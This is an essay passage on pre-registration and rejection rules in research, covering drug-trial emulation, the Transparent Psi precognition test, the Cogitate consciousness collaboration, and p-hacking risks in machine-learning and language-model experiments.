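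The team now proposes using emulation for questions that no trial has answered. Researchers would first emulate a finished trial, adjusting the set-up if necessary to reduce bias, then apply the same set-up to a new group of patients. They would correct the new estimate by the difference between the first estimate and the trial's result. If they adjusted the set-up after seeing a mismatch, agreement with the finished trial can't count as a successful prediction. The correction can also depend on whether researchers match patients on propensity scores or weight by them. When the team emulated SUSTAIN-6, an earlier semaglutide trial, the two methods produced small errors in opposite directions, so they would also correct the next estimate in opposite directions.

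New predictions still lack a firm rejection rule. In 2025 the team registered a prediction of SURPASS-CVOT, a trial of the diabetes drug tirzepatide, and planned to finish the analysis before the trial's results were public. In the entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prediction of the SURPASS-CVOT Cardiovascular Outcome Trial in Healthcare Claims Data (DUP-SURPASS)*, the team warned that failure to match the trial would not necessarily mean that claims data are inadequate. This is true of any single trial, since even near-identical trials sometimes disagree. The team therefore needs to state how many failed predictions would count against the method.

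COBRRA-AF would be a good trial to start with. It compares the same two blood thinners in people with an irregular heartbeat, and the team has rated its emulation of the trial as close and published a narrow interval of 0.66 to 0.71. DataLookout lists the trial's estimated completion date as 31 December 2027, which leaves time to agree on what result would count as a failed prediction.

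## Rejection rules agreed by opponents: precognition and theories of consciousness

Critics may not trust a rejection rule that the RCT-DUPLICATE team writes alone, because they tend to find a supporter's rule too easy to pass. Supporters, in turn, tend to find a critic's test unfair. In an adversarial collaboration, both sides agree on the rule before anyone collects data. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, took this approach to retest a famous experiment on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, used it to compare two theories of how the brain produces consciousness. The precognition test gave a clear answer. The consciousness test found failures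 for both theories, and people still disagree about what those failures mean.

### Bem's nine experiments

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show precognition. In the first, participants saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random after the guess, so nobody could have known the answer. Yet when the picture was erotic, participants guessed correctly in 53.1% of 1,560 trials. Chance alone would produce a hit rate at least that high about once in 125 such experiments.

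That figure assumes a single planned test. The experiment also included non-erotic pictures, which showed no such effect, so more than one result could have counted as a success. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* (2025) reports that many researchers were surprised to see the findings published and pointed to how much freedom psychologists have in designing and analysing their studies. Independent teams then failed to replicate the results. The episode worried psychologists who had no interest in the paranormal, because if ordinary methods could produce evidence for precognition across nine experiments, they could also produce evidence for other false claims.

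Each side could dismiss the other's best evidence. Supporters had further evidence from a 2016 paper in which Bem and three co-authors pooled 14 studies of this kind, 11 of which had found a positive effect. But pooling doesn't remove a bias that the studies share, and it leaves out unpublished studies. Sceptics could cite a pre-registered 2012 replication whose results supported chance as the explanation, but Bem objected that its pictures were unsuitable.

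### A design that both sides approved

Kekecs and colleagues called their study the Transparent Psi Project, after "psi", the usual name for supposed psychic effects. They drafted a protocol and sent it to a panel of 29 researchers, including Bem. Fifteen of the panel accepted the psychic interpretation of Bem's results and 14 did not. After two rounds of review, the panel agreed that the design was sound and secure against questionable research practices. The whole process took about nine months.

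The new study could not use Bem's original erotic pictures, for legal reasons, which might have led to the same objection as in 2012. This time, however, the panel had accepted the change before anyone knew the result. A journal then accepted the plan as a registered report. (Parapsychologists had experience with this format, since one of their journals tried an early version of it in the 1970s.)

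Each participant made 36 guesses, 18 of them with an erotic picture as the reward. The primary endpoint was the hit rate in the erotic trials, compared with 50%. The other 18 trials served only to keep the procedure close to Bem's. Every completed erotic trial counted, even if the participant left early. If only complete sessions had counted, the analysis would have excluded the wrong guesses of people who gave up after a bad start, and the hit rate would have risen without any precognition.

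The researchers planned to analyse the data first at 37,836 erotic trials, or about 2,100 participants. If the result was unclear, they would continue to 62,388 trials, then 86,958, 111,528 and finally 136,080, where they would stop whatever the data showed.

### Stopping on a Bayes factor

With five possible stopping points, the project needed a method that could tolerate repeated checks. It relied mainly on Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

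BF = P(data | chance) / P(data | precognition)

Suppose that precognition means a hit rate of exactly 53%, and that people make 1,000 guesses. If 500 are correct, then

BF = (0.5⁵⁰⁰ × 0.5⁵⁰⁰) / (0.53⁵⁰⁰ × 0.47⁵⁰⁰) ≈ 6.1

so the data are about six times as probable under chance. With 530 correct guesses, the data would be about six times as probable under precognition, and with 515 they would favour neither. If a second thousand guesses also produced 500 hits, the two factors would multiply, giving about 37.

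A reader multiplies the odds they gave beforehand by the Bayes factor to find out what to believe afterwards. Someone who started with even odds and sees a Bayes factor of 25 for chance should end at 25 to 1 for chance, a probability of 96%. A firm believer who started at 100 to 1 in favour of precognition should still favour it by 4 to 1.

The project set its threshold at 25 in either direction. This limits the probability of a false success to at most 4%, however often the researchers check. Any series of guesses that reaches 25 in favour of precognition is at least 25 times as probable under precognition as under chance. The probabilities of all such series add up to at most 1 under precognition, so they add up to at most 1/25 under chance.

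The result also depends on the hit rates expected from precognition, so the researchers calculated three versions. The first treated every rate from 50% to 100% as equally likely, the second used a range that Bem and two colleagues had proposed, and the third used Bem's original result. They added a regression that allowed for differences between participants and gave a confidence interval for the hit rate. An interval entirely below 51% would support chance, and any other interval entirely above 50% would support precognition. The study would stop early only if all four tests supported the same conclusion. If they did not agree after 136,080 trials, the outcome would be "inconclusive".

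Kekecs and colleagues simulated thousands of experiments to test this rule. If the true hit rate was 50% or at least 51%, the rule reached the right conclusion more than 95% of the time. It wrongly supported precognition in fewer than one experiment in 5,000. But if the true rate was 50.2%, the study would wrongly find strong support for chance more than half the time. The team acknowledged that the study could miss an effect that small.

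### The result and the later audit

The project took unusual precautions against error and fraud. The experiment ran on a central server, which sent the data straight to a public repository where anyone could follow the results almost as they came in. Experimenters had to film a practice session before they could test participants, and the lead researchers rejected 20 of the 47 videos. Outside auditors checked the software, the data and how experimenters ran the sessions. The panel had approved a written conclusion for each possible outcome.

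Ten laboratories in nine countries collected data between January 2020 and April 2022. The study stopped at the first analysis because all four tests supported chance. The 2,115 participants guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials, and the regression's 99.75% confidence interval ran from 49.11% to 50.67%. Kekecs and colleagues report that the data were 72 times as probable under chance as under the alternative hypothesis. This is the lowest of the three Bayes factors, and the published totals imply roughly 180 and 210 for the other two.

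Some parapsychologists argue that an average of 50% can come from one group that guesses better than chance and another that guesses worse. If so, people who did well on their odd-numbered trials should also have done well on their even-numbered ones, but the correlation was only 0.026. The experimenters' belief in the paranormal made no visible difference either. Most of the laboratory leaders were sceptics, but Patrizio Tressoldi, one of Bem's co-authors in 2016, led the laboratory in Padua that tested 291 of the participants.

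James Kennedy audited the study after publication and found that some of the safeguards had failed. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) listed five deviations from the protocol in a formal correction. The developer had not set up the planned real-time tracking of the software, and the server had overwritten its access logs every few days. The plan called for independent auditors, but the one who checked the software had published with the leader of a participating laboratory. Experimenters had restarted at least five sessions, and the team had added two test accounts to its list of exclusions after data collection began. These deviations probably did not change the null result, but the team accepts that some of them could have cast doubt on a positive one.

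The safeguards were better at preventing a false success than a false failure. Nobody could raise the hit rate by inventing participants, because the computer chose the side after each guess. But a sceptic could have hidden a real effect by having a program guess at random. Kekecs and colleagues say this did not happen but admit they can't easily prove it.

The panel had approved a modest conclusion in advance: this procedure was unlikely to yield evidence of extrasensory perception, but the effect might be too small or rare to detect, or might depend on unrecognised conditions. Kekecs, in *Transparent Psi Project*, an encyclopedia entry for the Society for Psychical Research, notes that debate continued over whether the test was definitive. Rabeyron (2020) had already raised a more radical objection in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, arguing that psi results lead to a paradox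 that calls into question whether the scientific method suits the subject. If this argument is a reason to set aside the failed experiments, it is equally a reason to set aside the successful ones.

### Two theories of consciousness

Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters think phi is probably highest in a network at the back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, in a sudden burst of activity called ignition. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is especially important for the broadcast.

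Phi and broadcasting are both hard to test directly, so supporters of the two theories worked with neutral researchers, the Cogitate Consortium, to agree on predictions about where and when brain activity would occur. The consortium collected and analysed the data.

Participants watched faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and in one of three orientations. They had to spot a few targets, such as one particular face. All the pictures were easy to see, so a faint image could not explain a missing brain signal. The consortium scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which locates brain activity precisely, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the timing of activity through the magnetic fields it creates. It also recorded from 34 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. For the MRI and MEG data, the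 researchers developed their analysis on about a third of the participants, registered it, and then applied it to the rest.

The first test concerned what participants were seeing. A theory would pass if a computer could use activity in the brain region it emphasised to distinguish two categories, such as faces and objects, and to distinguish the orientations of at least one category. The second test concerned how long the activity lasted, and a theory could pass if the predicted pattern appeared for just one feature, such as category. The third test concerned whether distant brain areas synchronised their activity.

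| What the test examined | Integrated information theory: prediction | Result | Workspace theory: prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The back of the cortex carries the most information, and adding the prefrontal cortex doesn't help | As predicted | The prefrontal cortex carries both category and orientation | Category yes; orientation only weakly, and only in MEG |
| Duration | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Yes for category, no for orientation | Prefrontal ignition when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Only when it appears |
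| Synchrony | Sustained, fast ("gamma") synchrony with early visual areas | Only brief, slower synchrony | Brief synchrony with the prefrontal cortex after about 0.3 seconds | Not with the registered measure, but found with an exploratory one |

Workspace theory failed most clearly on its prediction that prefrontal cortex would respond both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. The method was probably sensitive enough to detect it, since ten electrodes elsewhere showed the pattern and 123 of the prefrontal electrodes responded when pictures appeared.

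Integrated information theory did worst on synchrony. The synchrony that did appear came early, lasted less than 0.75 seconds and mostly reflected the areas' direct response to the picture. The theory's successes were also weaker than the table suggests. Many other theories predict that the back of the cortex carries information about what people see, so the content test was not very severe. The duration result rested partly on 25 electrodes, out of 657, that tracked how long the picture stayed on the screen, and the MEG data didn't confirm it.

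### How supporters explained the failures

Supporters of integrated information theory said the first two tests corroborated their view. They thought sparse electrode coverage quite possibly explained the missing synchrony, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, and complained that the consortium had relaxed the registered rule for selecting electrodes.

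The complaint about coverage is reasonable. The complaint about selection is weaker, because Ferrante and colleagues report similar results when they use only the active electrodes. The suggestion about lower frequencies is a new hypothesis, since the registered prediction specified gamma frequencies.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. The registered plan had already left them a possible defence. In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) expected ignition at the end of a picture only "if this offset is consciously detected", and elsewhere wrote that it would "possibly" occur. Participants looking for one particular face had little reason to notice when a letter vanished. A separate memory test had confirmed that people were conscious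 of the pictures, but not that they noticed each one disappear. Ferrante and colleagues reply that a blank screen is plainly a new experience and that the workspace should have registered it somehow.

In the 2023 protocol, the consortium hoped for "decisive evidence", but in 2025 it declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories. The prefrontal prediction, for example, also follows from some rival theories, so its failure counts against them too.

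### Auxiliary assumptions

Each of these defences attributes the failed prediction to an auxiliary assumption, something besides the theory that must be true for the prediction to follow. The synchrony prediction needed at least four: the relevant network had to be at the back of the cortex, its parts had to synchronise, they had to do so at gamma frequencies, and the electrodes had to be in the right places to detect it. A failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false.

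Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could respond to bad results by changing the proposed biology and keeping the mathematics. Melloni and colleagues had already called the location at the back of the cortex an "auxiliary prediction" of integrated information theory. Even after a complete failure, theorists could therefore have kept phi, much as people could drop the date from the Parkfield prediction when the earthquake came late and call the rest a success.

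Sometimes the assumption is at fault. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune in 1846. They later tried the same explanation for Mercury and searched for a planet that didn't exist. In both cases, astronomers could test the new assumption separately by looking for the planet.

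How much a failure should count against a theory depends on how sure people were of the assumptions. Suppose the prediction succeeds only if the theory T and a single assumption A are both true, and that the two are independent. After a failure, the probability that the theory is true is

P(T | failure) = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A))

Someone who was 70% sure of the theory and 60% sure of the assumption should still be 48% sure of the theory after a failed test. If they had been 95% sure of the assumption, their confidence in the theory should fall to 10%. Researchers can therefore make a failure more informative by checking the assumptions before they test the theory.

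A rejection rule can list the assumptions it depends on and how to check each one. For example, the Cogitate plan could have required at least 50 electrodes in the early visual areas before a lack of synchrony counted as a failure. With only 12, the electrode result would have been inconclusive, and the theory's supporters could not have been accused of making excuses. The plan could also have specified whether synchrony at lower frequencies would count.

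The precognition project had an easier task because its claim was about something directly observable. If people can sense where a picture will appear, they should guess its location correctly more often than chance. Supporters could still have blamed a null result on the pictures or on testing several people at once, but the panel had approved both.

### Writing a rejection rule

A rule needs a threshold for rejecting the claim as well as one for accepting it. The two projects set very different standards for rejection. The precognition project required a Bayes factor of 25 to conclude that there was no effect. For the registered synchrony test of integrated information theory, the electrode data gave Bayes factors between 1.15 and 4.9 in favour of no effect, none of which would have been conclusive by the precognition project's standard. Starting from even odds, a factor of 1.15 raises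 the probability of no effect only to 53%.

The rule should also state the smallest effect that matters, or supporters can answer any null result by proposing a smaller effect. The precognition panel approved a design built to detect a hit rate of 51%. The true rate could still be 50.2%, but that is a much weaker claim than Bem's 53.1%.

The smallest effect then determines how much data the test needs. For a simple one-sided test of a hit rate against 50%, with a 5% chance of a false success and a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of guesses is about

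n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the difference from 50%. Detecting a hit rate of 53% takes about 3,000 guesses, 51% takes about 27,000, and 50.2% takes nearly 680,000. With Bem's 1,560 guesses, such a test would miss a true hit rate of 51% about four times in five. A null result from a study that small would say little about whether a 51% effect exists.

A study also needs enough statistical power for the comparison that matters. Melloni and colleagues chose samples about 2.5 times the usual size, measured in total participants, but only four patients contributed to the comparison with early visual areas in the exploratory synchrony analysis of the electrode data.

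Some results will fall between the thresholds, so the rule needs to define an "inconclusive" outcome. Otherwise each side will claim the unclear results. The definition has to be set before anyone sees the results, because a supporter who can call a result inconclusive afterwards can avoid ever losing. Melloni and colleagues partly did this by marking some possible failures in advance as less conclusive because of the limits of the methods.

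Finally, the rule should say what supporters will give up if the prediction fails. It would be unrealistic to expect them to abandon a whole theory after one experiment, but they can agree to withdraw a specific claim. For workspace theory and disappearing pictures, a rule might read:

The prediction is that prefrontal activity will rise 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture disappears. This assumes that participants notice the disappearance and that the electrodes can detect the rise. To check the first assumption, a separate group will report when pictures disappear and must be correct in at least 90% of trials. To check the second, at least 100 prefrontal electrodes must respond when pictures appear, and the same analysis must find responses to disappearance in the visual cortex. If any check fails, the result is inconclusive. The smallest rise that matters is one-fifth of the rise when a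 picture appears, and simulations must show a 95% chance of detecting it. A Bayes factor of 25 for a rise of at least that size supports the prediction, a factor of 25 for no rise rejects it, and anything in between is inconclusive. If the prediction is rejected, supporters will withdraw the claim that prefrontal ignition accompanies every change people notice in what they see.

The numbers are only illustrations, but the consortium's data would have passed both electrode checks. The check on noticing is harder to get right, because people who have to report when a picture disappears will pay more attention to it than people looking for a particular face, so they may notice changes that the main group misses. The two sides would have to decide beforehand whether the check was good enough.

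*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in monkeys and mice that may offer another chance to settle such questions. Animal studies allow denser recording from early visual areas, which supporters of integrated information theory say they need to resolve the question of synchrony. If these recordings also show no sustained synchrony, supporters will find it much harder to attribute its absence to sparse electrode coverage.

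## Machine-learning studies: test sets, prompts and choice of model

The precognition project took more than two years to collect 37,836 guesses. A researcher can put that many questions to a language model in an afternoon, look at the answers, change the wording and start again. As a safeguard, machine-learning researchers test a model on data that played no part in building it. This works well against one kind of false success, but it leaves open several choices that a registered plan would fix in advance.

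### How a test set leaks

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of going home. A researcher splits the old records into three parts and fits each candidate model to the first part, the training data. The researcher compares the candidates on the second part, the validation data, then adjusts them and compares them again, perhaps dozens of times. By then the leading candidate may score well partly because it happens to suit the validation patients. The researcher therefore uses the third part, the test data, only once, at the end.

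A test set leaks if information from it reaches the model or influences the choice of model. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe several ways this happens. Some researchers include test records in the training data by mistake. Others use all the records to pick promising features (the variables a model predicts from) before splitting the data. A feature can also give away the answer, such as a billing code that the hospital enters only when a patient comes back. In forecasting, the leaked information may come from the future.

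The most tempting leak comes after a disappointing test result, when the researcher adjusts the model and tests it again. Suppose 20 models are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%. On a test set of 1,000 patients, the standard error of a measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) = 1.3 percentage points

and if the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 82.4% on average. With only 100 test patients it will score about 87.5%. Models that make the same mistakes gain less from this, but a reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much to subtract.

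### One task with two results

Even with a perfectly sealed test set, a researcher can choose a question that makes the model look good. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier research on predicting how often people will re-post a message on social media. Predicting whether a message will get at least ten re-posts gives an accuracy close to 100%. With the same dataset and model specification, predicting the number of re-posts gives an R-squared of about 35%, which is the share of the variation in that number that the predictions account for.

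The first figure is so high because few messages reach ten re-posts. If one in a hundred did, a model that always answered "no" would be right 99% of the time. Both figures can be valid estimates from untouched test data. But a researcher who tries both versions during validation may well publish the first as a success and leave out the second, which amounts to choosing the primary endpoint after seeing results.

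### Registering the problem and then the model

Hofman and colleagues propose registering a predictive study in two phases, because nobody can specify a final model before training has begun. In the first phase, before any training, the researcher states the question, the outcome, the features, how the data will be split and cleaned, the measure of success and the simpler models to be used for comparison. The researcher may look at each variable separately at this stage, since they need to know about missing values, but may not look at how the features relate to the outcome.

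The second phase comes after validation and before testing. The researcher records the final model, how they trained it, including the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), and any changes to the first form. They also declare whether they have already accessed the test data. In the sample answers, about predicting who survived the *Titanic*, the researcher first plans to use all 11 features and later reports dropping sex and age. Women and children had priority for the lifeboats, so a reader would want to know why the researcher dropped those features, but the form calls only for a list of changes, without reasons.

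The second form therefore allows a researcher to switch from predicting how many re-posts a message gets to predicting whether it gets more than ten, if they disclose the change. This is reasonable, because training often reveals real problems with the original question. Readers still have to notice the change and assess it.

Hofman and colleagues held 90-minute sessions with six PhD students in machine learning to see how people would use the forms. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome questions and 24 possible predictors. They received the training data in advance with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could study each variable but not search for correlations.

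Several students needed reminders to commit to a single choice. One wanted to register both a yes-or-no outcome and a numerical one. Another registered a plan to fill in missing values with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but used the mean because it was in the plan. Without the forms, both would probably have chosen based on their results.

The interviewers then asked what the students would do if the test accuracy was lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three said they would go back to the test data, for example to try a smaller network or different combinations of features. Two of those three then praised registration for discouraging people from choosing outcomes and measures after seeing results. They apparently agreed with the principle without recognising that going back to the test data would violate it.

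The sessions involved only six students from one department, with the form's designers on the call to remind them, so they can't show that registration makes published results more accurate. They show that researchers can fill in the forms, and that many would need more training to understand why the test data should be used only once. Few researchers get any practice, because AI research venues do not require registration, as Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) point out in *Reproducibility*, and the workshops at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 that tried reviewing plans before experiments drew few submissions.

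Registration is less necessary when someone else has already made the choices, as in a public competition, where the organisers set the outcome and the measure and keep the test answers secret. It is also less necessary for a company that applies its model to new customers every day, because the company will soon discover any overfitting.

### Language models as experimental subjects

Experiments on language models often have no test set. Researchers give a model the games and puzzles that psychologists give to people, either to replace human participants cheaply or to learn how the model itself behaves. They write the prompts for each study, so there is no standard version to compare them with.

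*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 choices that such experiments leave open to the researcher. Some, such as which outliers to remove, are familiar, but others rarely arise in research on people. These include picking the model and its version, rewording the prompt, changing the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), and letting the model reason at greater length in one condition than in another. If the model refuses to answer, the researcher can ask again, leave the refusal out or count it as an answer.

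To show how much this matters, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. The simulation crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions

On the usual scale, 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means the estimates moved all the way to it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 versions ranged from below 0, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that they do the opposite. The researcher could even claim robustness by reporting three models that agree, since nine models provide 84 sets of three.

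Less of this variation is arbitrary than the range suggests. Only the outlier rule is a choice about how to analyse a given set of answers. The other factors change the experiment, and some models may really anchor more than others, as some people do. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real. The simulation does show that a result from one model and one prompt is a poor basis for a general claim about language models.

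Vaccaro's registration template requires the exact model version, such as a dated release instead of a brand name, and every prompt word for word. It also requires the settings, the number of retries, the rules for excluding malformed answers and refusals, and the test researchers will use to judge the claim. If a second model scores the answers, the plan must also include its version and instructions. Researchers who want to make a general claim can register a set of models and prompts and a rule for combining the results, but they must then report every result.

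The template's most unusual requirement is a pilot history, which states how many prompts and models the researcher tried before registration. If there is no real effect and the tests are independent, a researcher who tries 15 prompts has a 54% chance of getting at least one result that is significant at the 5% level. In a study with human participants, the researcher could register the version that produced this false positive and run it on new people, and the effect would usually disappear. With a language model it may persist, because a phrase that pushes one model towards the desired answer for some irrelevant reason will probably do so again in the registered run.

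### Whether a one-dollar experiment needs a plan

Some of the economists who pioneered these experiments doubt that registration is worth the trouble. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), quoted by Vaccaro, argue in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that registration has no obvious benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". High costs used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, but they also prevented readers from checking the results. If a rerun is nearly free, a doubtful reader can try it.

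In the February 2026 version of their paper, Horton and colleagues compare experiments on simulated people to economic theory, although the experiments resemble empirical research. Economists do not register the equations they try before settling on a model, because they expect to test the model against real behaviour later. Horton and colleagues say that results from simulated people also still need to be confirmed with real people.

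Experiments on language models are easy to rerun, so researchers can check whether a result holds under many variations. Horton and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with six different political outlooks and judge whether it was fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They then repeated the experiment in ten other languages, with ten rewritten scenarios, and with ten more that they had asked GPT-4 to design to produce different answers. The political pattern held up, which is better evidence of robustness than a single registered run with one prompt would have been.

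Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when experiments are easy to run, since a researcher can now try hundreds of versions and publish one, and the paper will look as if there had been only one. Sharing the code doesn't solve this, because the code reproduces only the version that worked. Vaccaro also compares such experiments to meta-analysis, in which researchers pool published studies. Reanalysing old papers takes very little effort, which is why many journals and researchers now endorse registering the plan.

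Vaccaro's argument is stronger when the simulation itself is the evidence, as in a paper claiming that a model is biased. A reader can rerun the published prompt for a dollar and get the published answer. But to find out whether that answer is typical, the reader has to write and run other prompts, and few will bother. Some can't, because companies withdraw old models. Horton and colleagues' first draft, for example, used versions of GPT-3 that are no longer available. When a simulation only suggests what to try on human participants, however, only the plan for the human study matters.

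### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

An accurate time stamp on a drug trial's registration is evidence that the plan preceded the results, because recruiting patients takes months. With a language model, a researcher can run an experiment, register the version that worked and run it again, all in one day. Neither side's arguments resolve this problem. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to confirm that they have not yet collected data, but readers cannot verify this.

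Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a way to reduce p-hacking with LLMs. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, registers it publicly along with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released. Among the 20 models they studied, the median wait would have been about ten days.

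Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. Given the date, none should have been. In the other, models judged which day was lower in calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings and counted a combination as "hacked" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

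In the review task, 17 of the 23 settings that hacked one model (74%) failed to hack the next one. In the diary task, 32 of 44 (73%) failed. In March 2026 the researchers registered their own study and waited six days for the next model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven settings that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because a model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach the 53% cutoff about 31% of the time. About a quarter of all usable results in that task reached it, by a count from the published results. Of the settings that had worked on one model, 27% worked on the next, so they were hardly more likely to work than any other setting. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, which Thomas and colleagues give as the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Most of these "hacks" were probably noise, and running the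 same model on new diaries might also have shown this. In the review task, settings that had worked once were about twice as likely as the average setting to work on the next model. Some of those hacks therefore seem to have been real, though most still failed on the new model.

The better argument for the method is that hardly anybody except the developer's staff and pre-release testers can tune a prompt on a model that isn't out yet. But the method only suits claims about language models in general. A researcher studying one particular model has to use that model, and has to convince readers in some other way that the plan came first.

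### A verdict under the author's own rule

Two studies from 2026 rely on dated files that their authors kept themselves. İşcan (*Falsification, Not Exposure*, 2026) asked what helps a small language model correct a program that has failed its tests. Programmers often show the model its own faulty code and ask it to try again. İşcan compared this with four alternatives on 290 cases, each pairing one of three small models with a Python task that the model had failed on every earlier attempt. The model made four new attempts under each condition.

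| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed code and the tests it had failed | 26 |
| The failed tests only | 15 |
| Its failed code and general advice in the same format (placebo) | 11 |
| Its failed code only | 8 |

The plan contained two co-primary claims. One was that a fresh start would beat seeing the failed code, and the other was that the code with the failed tests would beat the code alone. A secondary claim was that real test results would beat the placebo. For each comparison, İşcan counted only the cases that one condition solved and the other didn't. The fresh start won 25 of these and the failed code won 7. If the two were equally good, each such case would be like the toss of a coin, and the probability of 25 or more wins in 32 is

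p = Σ C(32, k) / 2³², for k from 25 to 32

which is about 0.001. The other two comparisons came out at 21 to 3 and 22 to 7, and all three passed after correction for multiple tests.

Under İşcan's rule, the result counted as "certified" only if both co-primary claims passed, and both did. Another rule barred İşcan from recommending the winning condition universally if the cases that only the losing condition solved came to more than 2% of all 290. Seven cases (2.4%) were solved only in the failed-code condition, so the paper does not advise programmers always to start afresh.

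The claim that the content of the feedback matters is much less secure than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. The two co-primary claims came from unplanned comparisons in an earlier run on the same 290 cases. İşcan generated new programs for the second run, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of the first set of outputs, but it could still hold only for those 290 cases. In 60 other cases, both co-primary comparisons went the same way as before, but by only one case each, and the placebo beat the real test results by 3 to 1. These numbers are too small to refute the claim. In a later, unregistered follow-up on 69 cases where the model had come close to a solution, the real test results beat the placebo by only one case.

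The study also failed its own audit twice. İşcan had written that any failed check would produce the verdict "audit failure". One check, for outputs copied from the earlier run, flagged 34 of the 7,000 programs. İşcan found that the two runs had used different random seeds and that small models given identical prompts sometimes write identical code. He then amended the audit so that matching output no longer counted as a failure. The second failure, in an extra experiment, occurred because a program searched for 60 cases in the wrong file. İşcan reports the original verdicts next to the amended ones and accepts that an amended audit carries less weight than an unchanged plan registered elsewhere.

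Both explanations are plausible, but readers can't check them, because İşcan has not made the plan, the programs or the audit records public and offers them only on request. What readers can check is the arithmetic, since the paper gives the counts. (Anyone who does so will find that one p-value in the conclusion is ten times too large.)

### A plan with labelled additions

Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a language model to refuse to act on claims that the evidence doesn't support, such as a causal claim that ignores an obvious confound. Yin labels each part of the design as original, added later or retrospective. The original plan, dated 1 September 2026, fixed the four models to compare, eight predictions and their thresholds. Yin added measures between 4 and 7 September. After the data existed, Yin also wrote some of the reasoning that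 links the design to other research.

Yin reports that training raised correct refusals from 25% to 100%, but this main result uses a measure labelled as a later addition. The prompts for that measure told the model to act on a claim without first inviting it to evaluate the claim. When the prompt did invite an evaluation, the untrained model already refused correctly 75–85% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Yin gives this as the reason for relying on the added measure. The reason is sensible, but the headline endpoint was still not in the original plan, and a reader who saw only "pre-registered" in the abstract could easily think it was.

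Yin also reports that two of the eight predictions turned out wrong. One was that training would help more on questions with a definite answer than on questions without one, but the opposite happened. Yin discusses this under the heading "The reversal that strengthens the thesis". If a failed prediction strengthens the thesis, it is hard to see what the prediction was testing. Yin had specified the direction of the result in the plan, but not what to give up if the direction was wrong.

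The 100% comes from 40 answers to repeated versions of only eight task templates, which is weaker evidence than answers to 40 separate tasks. The training prompts came from the same families of tasks, and Yin has no record of a check that none of the test items appeared among them, so there could have been the kind of leak that Hofman and colleagues warn about. AI models rated the answers in two sessions, but Yin did not record which models they were. The choice of rater can matter a great deal. For a comparison model trained on mismatched answers, the automatic judge marked 56% of the responses correct, while the models in the rating sessions marked 5% correct.

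### What a self-held record establishes

Yin writes that the local records are "not a third-party notarization", and İşcan makes a similar admission. File dates are easy to change, and an author can rewrite the whole history even in Git, the program most researchers use to track versions of their code. Yin also claims only that the plan preceded the "formal" results, so informal results could have come first.

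A self-held record does commit the author to specific statements that other people can compare with the paper. A record that includes things an author would prefer to leave out, such as a failed audit or a wrong prediction, is also somewhat reassuring, because someone who invented a plan afterwards would have little reason to include them. That reassurance is limited here, because the main claim survived in both studies and the admissions did little harm to either paper.

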